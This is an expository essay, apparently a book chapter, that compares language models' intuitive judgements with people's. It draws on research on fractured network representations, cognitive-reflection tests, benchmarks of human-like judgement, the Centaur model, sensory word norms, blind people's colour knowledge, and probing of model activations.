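In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. This mistake is especially likely with intuition, because people remember the fire commander's hunch that saved a crew and forget the hunches that proved wrong.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can rarely check that two systems behave identically on every possible input. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) could do so in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* because they used very small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position, as two coordinates and a distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input.

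One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the site produced a new generation by changing the networks that drew them. There was no set target, and after many generations somebody arrived at a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull's network in layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layout but random weights and trained it in the standard way until it drew the same skull. They liken the bred network to a human brain and the trained network to a language model that has learned to reproduce the brain's outputs, though they call the analogy imperfect.

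The two pictures look the same, but the networks that produce them are very different inside. Kumar and colleagues plotted what each neuron computed at every point of the picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. In the copy, the two sides form separately, in irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

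They then varied the weights one at a time. In the bred network, changing a single weight could make the skull open its mouth or wink, and the result usually still looked like a skull. In the copy, changing any weight only deformed the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

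The researchers also varied many of the copy's weights together in random directions, but this revealed no order either. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. The training method may not be the only cause, since in an earlier experiment, networks that evolved towards a fixed target picture were also more bloated than the Picbreeder originals. It seems to matter more that Picbreeder's visitors came across symmetry early and then built on it.

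A network that learns one picture, such as the skull, gains nothing from representing symmetry as a general rule, while a language model meets the same regularities in a huge number of texts. Findings about one may therefore not apply to the other. Kumar and colleagues do report some signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. Its answers do not show whether it had acquired a single procedure for counting or just had separate procedures that covered more cases.

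The copy also produces a perfect skull. Its internal disorder causes trouble only when its weights change, as they would in any further training. So the experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of a model's present judgements than about how well the model could build on them. Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured networks to do worse where training examples are scarce.

### Many mechanisms at once

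Researchers have found both orderly structure and a good deal of clutter inside language models. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) conclude from this work that models have real but unfamiliar forms of understanding. They treat understanding as grasping connections. A model may connect many descriptions of one thing, so that the same internal pattern responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It may also learn facts that connect different things, or keep track of a situation as it changes. At the highest level, it may replace many memorised answers with a compact procedure that also works on new cases.

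Block's machine does none of this. But Beckmann and Queloz also find that models keep memorised passages and crude shortcuts alongside their better procedures, and use many of them at once. When Claude 3.5 completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, while the name separately makes basketball more likely and the alternatives less likely. The model also adds numbers by combining several partial calculations. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members differ widely in expertise and rarely consult one another.

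Merullo and colleagues partly separated a model's recall from its reasoning by removing the parts of the model that matter only for particular inputs and keeping those that matter for many. The model became worse at reciting passages and at answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived.

A model can also make a mistake even when one of its mechanisms works correctly. Researchers found a circuit, a group of components that work together, that handles the logical form of an argument correctly. Other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content sometimes override it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if the premises are absurd, for example that all vegetations are institutions. People make this mistake too, as Ku and colleagues note. But even a shared error is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, unless researchers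 also know what causes the error in people.

Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice and override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They conclude that we should not trust a model as much as a person with the same record, however broad the model's success. This is persuasive for science and careful argument, but less so for intuition, where people answer before looking for any principles. Most people who guess Julie's grades from her early reading do not notice the shortcut they are taking, and human snap judgement may combine shortcuts in much the same way as a model does.

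### When the difference matters

In practice, when two systems give the same outputs, they do so on the cases somebody has tested, and their mechanisms affect what they do on the rest. Most users would have no reason to care how each one worked if the two agreed on every case they would ever be given.

Different inner workings can lead to different errors. GPT-4, released in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. Ku and colleagues trace this to its training in predicting text, where 30 is more common than 29. Someone counting one letter at a time would find 29 about as easy as 30, so a person checking the model's work would not know to look for errors at 29.

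A model can also be useful because its errors differ from a person's. Suppose a nurse and a model each miss one infected infant in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. If they rely on the same cues and miss the same infants, the model adds nothing to the nurse's judgement.

Mechanisms that agree on familiar cases can also give different answers on unfamiliar ones. If the model had learned to predict infection from whether a nurse ordered a blood test, it could do very well in a hospital where nurses order the test only when they are worried. In a hospital that tests every infant, the same mechanism would predict infection in all of them, while an experienced nurse could still use the signs she sees in the child.

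Even when the imagined model's verdicts matched a nurse's, the explanations for them would also differ. Interviewers learned new signs of infection from the nurses in Klein's research. From the model they would learn only that a nurse had already been worried, and to learn that they would need to know what information the model was using, which researchers can seldom determine. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports successes in explaining particular abilities, but concludes that the methods are still far from explaining everything these models do.

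## Tests that compare models' quick judgements with people's

Most studies of intuition in language models look only at the models' answers. Researchers ask a model questions that psychologists have already asked people, then compare the answers. They can do this with any model, including those whose inner workings outsiders can't examine.

### The bat and the ball

The cognitive reflection test consists of short sums that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

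2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10, and *x* = 0.05.

Psychologists usually take "10 cents" as a sign that someone went with a first impression and did not check it.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave the test to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The original items were probably in the models' training text, so the researchers used 150 new ones. One, which appears in their 2022 preprint *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, is about a potato that costs $1 more than a camera.

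The smallest models mostly missed the point of the questions. GPT-1, asked for a number of days, answered "a lot". Larger models fell into the trap, and the ChatGPT models then largely avoided it:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their working before answering, which might have explained the improvement. So the researchers told them to answer as briefly as possible, without explanation. GPT-4 still got 88% right, and GPT-3.5's score did not change significantly.

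The results were similar for 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid (it is in Barcelona). GPT-3 answered 72% of these as though the assumption were true, although it answered follow-up questions about the relevant facts correctly. GPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

Hagendorff and colleagues liken GPT-3's errors to human intuition, but also credit the ChatGPT models with "well developed intuitions" for avoiding such errors. Both descriptions could be right, since people's intuitions include both a nurse's skilled hunch and the guess about Julie's grades. But if making the errors and avoiding them can both count as intuition, a model's score alone cannot show whether it has intuition.

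The same error may also have different causes in people and models. A person who says 10 cents could often have done the sum but didn't stop to do it. GPT-3, answering straight away, had no slower method to use, which may be why it gave the intuitive wrong answer more often than people did.

Right answers are also hard to interpret. GPT-3 initially solved none of the bat-and-ball items, but got 78% right after being given 30 solved examples. On another kind of item, it went from 2% to 92% after only two examples, because those can be solved by repeating a number from the question. Hagendorff and colleagues think the later models may have seen many similar puzzles in training. Simon would still call this recognition, but the model may be recognising the puzzle rather than the relation between the prices. Changing the question so that the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball,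 could test this. The ball would then cost 10 cents, but a model that has only learned the usual trick would answer 5 cents.

Other tests of human biases give mixed results. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested models of the GPT-4 generation and found that most of their wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. GPT-3.5 made the human error most often, but in only 21.7% of cases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people on a puzzle about how to test a rule, where people tend to look for confirming cases. The models did better than people, except ChatGPT in Russian. But when they judged how common certain words are, they often showed the human bias towards words that come to mind easily.

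### Judgements with no right answer

Many intuitions cannot be marked right or wrong. For example, when two people both contribute to an accident, there is no reference answer for how much each is to blame, but people's ratings still follow a pattern. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reproduce such patterns. It converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The experiments cover moral judgement, other people's wishes and beliefs, cause and effect, and the behaviour of physical objects.

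Their main score is *R*², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's. It is 1 when the averages rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 when they are unrelated. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with video. When the researchers compared one half of the human participants with the other, they got between 0.92 and 0.95, after correcting for the smaller groups.

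Comparing two halves of the same pool of participants may make the gap look somewhat too wide. Wu and colleagues also recruited 521 new people to repeat 15 of the experiments. The new participants' averages still matched the original ones more closely than Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers did, with an *R*² of 0.84 compared with 0.62.

A model that rated blame at 30, 50 and 70 where people said 10, 20 and 30 would still get a perfect *R*². *R*² also ignores disagreement among people. Models gave nearly the same answer every time, so to compare the spread of answers, the researchers had to ask each model how likely each response was. That tests what the model can say about a range of opinions rather than its own judgement.

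Greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain why the models differ from people. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, but on those Gemini 3.1 Pro got 73% right and people got 79%, which is not a significant difference. The model also matched people best where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs.

Models' agreement with people's judgements improved much more slowly than their scores in mathematics and programming over the same period. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers can automatically check a proof or a program and reward the model for it, but have no comparable way to check a judgement about blame.

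Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people least well on physical reasoning. In an older study of this kind of reasoning, *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs of wooden block towers and asked whether each was stable. People were right only about 66% of the time, and GPT-4V did slightly better than chance. The researchers also asked how responsible one block was for holding up the others, and Claude 3 Opus answered 100 every time.

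### Questions that people find easy

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) instead wrote 136 questions that have definite answers and look too easy to be worth asking, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They made four versions of each, changing names, word order or layout, and asked each of 18 models every version six times.

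On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time, but their chance of getting all four versions right four times in a row averaged 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

People took a different test from the models, so the results don't show that models lack people's steady common sense. Each person answered only the first version of a question, once, and people were right 91% of the time, less often than the best models. Someone with an independent 91% chance of being right on every try would get 16 answers in a row right with probability 0.91¹⁶, or about 22%. People's errors are surely not independent, so the true figure would be higher, but nobody measured it.

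People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had most trouble with tasks that people found easy, such as counting objects and reading text in pictures. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. These models had learned from pictures as well as text, so a lack of pictures in training cannot explain these errors.

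Kelly and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before answering, which comes closer to testing quick judgement. On a single try, Gemini 4 Argon was right 94% of the time with a lot of reasoning and 89% with none. Its consistency fell more, from 77% to 57%. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning short lowered its consistency by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions, but by three points on vision questions.

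These scores do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. Other studies from November 2026 differ on how bad the problem is. In *HumanVQA* (2026), at least 85% of people answered each of 518 questions about images correctly. Eleven strong models all solved 261 of these, and only two were missed by nine or more models. But in *HumanSightBench* (2026), the best of eight models solved just 65.6% of the questions in three tries, although the researchers included only questions that people could solve. The size of the gap between people and models evidently depends a lot on which pictures and models researchers choose.

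### A model trained on people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a model called Centaur directly on human behaviour. They started from Llama 3.1, a text-only model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Their data came from 160 psychology experiments, written out in words, and included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees the payout each time. The researchers added new weights to Llama, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and trained these to predict each person's next choice.

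The researchers then tested Centaur on people whose choices it had not seen. They measured the average surprisal of each person's actual choice, which is lower when a model gives that choice a higher probability. Centaur scored 0.44, equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of 64%. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks scored 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people better than Llama did on logic puzzles, which its extra training had not included. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it.

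Llama's score is perhaps more interesting than Centaur's for learning what text can teach. Llama wasn't trained on this collection, yet it predicted people's choices almost as well as the psychologists' models did. Centaur was trained on millions of choices, which makes it more like Goldberg's formulas for imitating clinicians.

Like those formulas, Centaur can predict a judgement without explaining it, an objection Bowers and colleagues raise in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues point out that according to any serious theory of memory, people should not remember long lists better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict that result if it were in the data. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with only 35%. But Centaur had trained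 on people's choices, so this difference does not show that its design is specific to human minds.

Centaur may not always need a description of the task, either. Someone who has pressed the same key nine times will often press it again, whatever the task. Xie and Zhu found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns in earlier choices. In a test on four tasks, reported in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When the researchers removed everything except the list of choices, Centaur beat those models on two.

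The false instruction is not a very fair test, because Centaur was meant to predict people's answers, and the record it was given showed that people were not answering "J" every time. The other two conditions are more informative, though Centaur did better with the original instructions, so it was making some use of them.

Even so, Centaur's predictions can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues started with a simple rule in which people follow the majority and the most reliable expert breaks a tie. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found people siding with a more reliable expert against the majority. When they changed the rule to weigh the majority and the experts' reliability together, it fitted the choices as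 well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, was simple enough to understand.

### Ruling out other explanations

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell regards AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and wants researchers to adapt methods that psychologists developed for studying babies and animals. In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she draws a warning from Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to tiny movements by the people watching, and failed when he could see nobody who knew the answer. To find this out, Pfungst had to remove a cue that should have made no difference, because setting harder sums would not have revealed it.

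A language model may be answering from memory of the test. Wu and colleagues asked models to name the paper that each experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the correct paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but it did not match people significantly better on experiments whose paper titles it recalled more accurately. This is only partly reassuring, since a model might have learned a finding without remembering the paper's title. Kelly and colleagues have kept 432 of their 544 questions private so that future models cannot learn them.

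The exact form of a question also affects the results. In one group of four spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers. Researchers who had used a single version could have concluded that the models had the ability or that they lacked it, depending on which version they chose. In about 8% of all wrong answers, the model gave the solution to a familiar puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. Shah and colleagues warn that a general tendency to answer "yes" can also make a model look more human than it is.

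Some researchers treat the length of a model's written reasoning as equivalent to a person's response time, but that length depends heavily on a setting the user chooses. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 4 Neon produced about 9,900 pieces of text per question at its highest reasoning setting and about 800 at its lowest, and it was right 97% of the time at both. The people worked at their own pace and typically took a minute or more, so many of their answers were not snap judgements either. A closer test of intuition would give people a few seconds and allow the model no written reasoning.

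## Ratings of colour, taste and movement by models and people

If text leaves out how a lemon tastes and how a ball feels in the hand, a model trained on text should do badly on questions about taste and touch. Psychologists have asked people such questions for decades, usually about single words, such as how strongly they experience "lemon" by tasting. They call collections of the average answers norms, which researchers can use to compare a model with thousands of people at once.

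In an early comparison, *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudnesses, tastes, consonants and timbres. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six domains. They also reproduced the familiar colour wheel and arranged pitches in a spiral, with notes an octave apart lying close together.

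Marjieh and colleagues treated this as a lower bound on what language conveys about perception, since a better learner might extract more from the same text. But the colour questions may have been easier than they seem, because the colours were given as hex codes, which specify the amounts of red, green and blue. A model can compare two of these codes as numbers without knowing anything about how the colours look.

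### Eighteen features of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They took human ratings from the Glasgow Norms (829 people) and the Lancaster Norms (3,500 people), which share about 4,442 words. They used seven features that do not concern a particular sense or movement, including how pleasant a word is (valence), how exciting it is (arousal) and how easy it is to picture (imageability). Six more features cover sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. The last five measure how far people experience something through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, head or torso.

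GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro rated the words. They received almost the same instructions as the human participants. When the researchers asked "to what extent do you experience" something, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

People also disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues measured how well pairs of individuals agreed on each feature and how well each model agreed with individuals. The table shows the number of features on which a model's agreement with people was not reliably lower than people's agreement with one another.

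| | Non-sensory features | Sensory features | Motor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM 2 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

This standard is fairly lenient. Suppose each person's ratings are a mixture of the common opinion and independent quirks, and that two people's ratings correlate at 0.5. The common opinion then correlates with each person's ratings at √0.5, or about 0.71. A model that reproduced only the common opinion would therefore exceed the human benchmark of 0.5. This may be why all four models agreed with individuals on valence and arousal better than individuals agreed with each other. Three of the models still fell below the benchmark on every sensory and motor feature, so they were probably missing something that people share.

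GPT-4 did much better, matching people on sight, touch, taste, inner sensations, and movements of the hand and head. Its average ratings correlated with people's at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand movements, compared with 0.93 for valence.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. Writers may seldom describe movements, in which case the information is missing from the text, or people's knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The ratings cannot show which is right.

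The ratings also cannot show whether a model can use what it knows. In people, sensory ratings predict other behaviour, such as judgements about whether keys jingle, but nobody has shown that a model's ratings do the same. A model could correctly report that people experience baking largely through smell and still not help anyone decide when to take the bread out, the kind of judgement Simon's cook makes.

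### Pasta, noodles and roses

Comparing one feature at a time can hide how things relate. People might give pasta and roses similarly high ratings for smell, but they think of pasta as more like noodles than roses, since noodles also look and taste like it. To capture these relations, Xu and colleagues used a standard method called representational similarity analysis.

The method treats a word's ratings as coordinates. Suppose someone rates pasta 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles 2 and 5, and roses 4 and 0. The distance between pasta and noodles is

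√((3 − 2)² + (5 − 5)²) = 1.

Pasta is about 5.1 from roses, and noodles are about 5.4. Suppose a model gives pasta 1 and 3, noodles 1 and 4, and roses 3 and 1. Its distances are 1 between pasta and noodles, 2.8 between pasta and roses, and 3.6 between noodles and roses. The researcher lists the distances for every pair of words, once for the person and once for the model, and calculates how well the two lists agree in rank order. Here they agree perfectly, although every rating the model gave differs from the person's, because the analysis compares only the order of the distances between words.

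On this measure, the two OpenAI models' average correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory features, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movement. The results for movement are therefore more consistent across models than those for the senses. Xie and Alanwar's idea that text conveys how things compare better than how they feel fits the OpenAI models reasonably well, but not the Google ones.

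### Whether pictures made the difference

The four models date from 2023. Two of them, GPT-4 and Gemini, were trained on images as well as text, which let Xu and colleagues estimate what the images contributed. In people's ratings, some features, such as imageability and touch, correlate strongly with sight, while taste barely correlates with it. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the features that correlate strongly with sight. The strength of this correlation explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM 2.

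The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. GPT-4's taste ratings matched people's, while GPT-3.5's were far off, and photographs alone seem unlikely to teach a model about taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4.

Other studies offer little evidence that learning from images is what matters. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, tested eight models on the same two sets of norms. They too found that models agreed less with people on the senses, but models that had learned from images did no better than the others when rating sight.

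*How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* (Hagihara and Miyazawa, 2026) compared people's ratings of 695 words that children learn early, such as "peach" and "hug", with ratings by two sizes of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1. The ratings covered 21 features. Averaged over the features, both Llama models, which are text-only, agreed with people about as well as the full-sized GPT-4o. In ratings of sight, the larger Llama model was far from people and the smaller one was noticeably closer, a difference that neither training on images nor greater size explains.

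Hagihara and Miyazawa's results also don't divide neatly into sensory and non-sensory ratings. All four models correlated with people above 0.82 on how easily a body can interact with a thing, which sounds like a question about bodily experience. They did badly on movements of the foot, mouth, head and torso, as in Xu's study, but also on arousal, with correlations below 0.45. The models may have done badly on arousal because people disagree a lot about it. In Xu's study, the models predicted an individual's arousal ratings better than another person's ratings did.

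These studies are newer than Xu's, but they tested no models from after 2024, so they do not show how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

### Poor answers from models that may know better

A low score may also result from the scoring method. People rate "lemon" 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o gave it 4.49, while Google's small model Gemma-2-9B gave it 0.01, a clear failure. But most words have almost no taste, and the rank correlation Xu and colleagues used gives a lot of weight to whether a model and people agree on which of two such words has slightly less. Conde and colleagues found considerably better agreement on taste and smell with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which gives more weight to words like "lemon". Xu's comparison with pairs of people partly guards against this problem because it scores the people in the same way.

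How closely a model's ratings match people's may also depend on how the question is worded and which words are rated. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than random numbers. Hagihara and Miyazawa, who told the same model that it was a native English speaker and gave it all 695 words at once, found its ratings for sight relatively similar to people's.

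Wu, Conde and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of English words. Its agreement with people on the representational similarity measure rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Some of this improvement must come from the ratings, which contain indirect information about human experience.

But the model also improved on things the training ratings did not cover. After training on Dutch words, it scored 0.577 on English ones. The Dutch ratings concerned only the senses, yet its agreement on movement rose from 0.105 to 0.345. The model probably already had this knowledge but had not been expressing it in its ratings. The form of the training mattered a great deal, because training the model to answer questions about the senses barely improved its ratings.

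### Predicting ratings from word vectors

Researchers can also try to predict human ratings from patterns of word use, without asking a model questions. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected ratings from 291 native speakers of Mandarin on the same 11 sensory and motor features as the Lancaster Norms. They then fitted simple regressions to predict the ratings from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise how writers use each word.

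The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.62 on average. For comparison, the new ratings correlated at 0.623 with an earlier Chinese collection of human ratings for the words they shared. The two figures are close partly by luck, since they cover different sets of words, but simple word statistics evidently contain a good deal of what people report about their senses. The distances between words could also be recovered, with a correlation of 0.540.

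The regressions did better on sight and hearing than on taste and smell. This could mean people write less informatively about taste and smell, or just that the regressions had few examples to learn from, since only 19 of the 3,000 words had smell as their strongest feature. Wu, Conde and colleagues had the same problem in English, where most words have taste and smell ratings below 1.

The arrangement of the words came from how they are used in text, but fitting the regressions required human ratings to identify which direction in that arrangement corresponded to loudness or touch. The result therefore counts against the claim that text omits sensory information, but it does not show that a model trained on text alone would identify these directions.

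### What people born blind know

People born blind also have to learn about visible things without seeing them. They cannot perceive colour through their other senses, so most of what they know about it must come from language.

In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 Dutch speakers who had been blind from birth or early childhood and 17 sighted ones to rate how strongly people in general experience 100 things through each sense, a task much like Xu's. The average rating for sight was 4.09 out of 5 among blind participants and 4.36 among sighted ones, which was not a reliable difference in such a small study. The blind participants gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 against 2.74), so their own experience, which a model lacks, apparently influenced what they said about people in general.

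Evidence suggests that blind people can understand how colour works without knowing the colours of particular objects. This is almost the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke thought, which was that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but would never understand what that meant. In one study, only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white, while all the sighted ones did. But blind people understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the US National Eye Institute (2021). They also expect two stop signs to match in colour more often than two cars. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many blind people associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, such as red with "hot" and blue with "cold".

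Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied how blind people learn what animals look like. Twenty people born blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers recorded how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then compared these patterns between the groups, much as representational similarity analysis does. The patterns correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put swans with sheep and polar bears, and pigs with flamingos. The blind participants' piles did not show these groupings.

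Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If blind people had learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people found by far the easiest to put into words. But colour was where the two groups differed most. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird, but can't work out in the same way that a flamingo is pink.

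Language models can rely on memory much more than people can. GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls, so it gets more of these facts right than many blind people do. Some smaller models give green as the colour of bananas, perhaps because writers mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Blind people do not seem to make this mistake.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. This question is harder to answer from memory. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Bright colours help half of the objects do their job, and both groups of people and GPT-4 gave those objects more colours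 than the others.

On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of individual people, whether blind or sighted. GPT-4 correlated at 0.60 with blind people but only 0.23 with sighted people on the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy tale book had than the manual. With 30 pairs, some of this gap could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if GPT-4 and blind people both relied on language while sighted people partly remembered books they had seen.

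Hauptman and colleagues describe this GPT-4 as text-only, but Xu and colleagues classify a version from about the same time as trained on images. A version that accepts only text may still have been trained on images, so the experiment does not settle how much a model can learn from text alone.

People's explanations suggest how they reached their answers. Sighted people mentioned books they owned, and blind people said that bright colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4's explanations are less informative. For the instruction manual, it wrote "Most I've seen usually have a base color", as a sighted person might.

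## Reading structure from a model's activations

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its activations to study how it represents the things it is judging, which its answers and explanations don't show. Many of them have found layouts in the activations that resemble maps, timelines and colour wheels.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They fed in the names of 39,585 places, such as "Los Angeles" or "Caspian Sea", one at a time. For the last piece of each name, they saved the activations at every layer, which are a list of 4,096 numbers per layer in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

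They then trained a linear probe, which predicts a place's latitude by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight and adding up the results. It predicts longitude in the same way with a second set of weights. If *A* holds the activations, with one row for each place, and *Y* holds the true coordinates, training finds the weights *W* that minimise

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + *c*‖*W*‖².

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training places. Training the probe does not change the language model. Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on places they had left out of its training, and did the same for five other sets of names.

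*R*² is the share of the variation in the true values that a probe's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

| | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Llama 2, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
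| Death years of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes that could also use nonlinear relationships did hardly any better. Asking for a place's location before giving its name made little difference, so the model apparently retrieves the location whether or not it is asked.

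Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that Llama 2 has "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not claim to have found a full one, since a map does not predict what will happen next.

### What a good score can hide

Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it may learn the task from them even if the model has not organised the information itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because these labels were random, a probe could only memorise them word by word.

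A linear probe got 97.2% of the parts of speech right and 71.2% of the random labels. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe learned the random labels almost as well as the parts of speech, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although even the linear one memorised many of the random labels.

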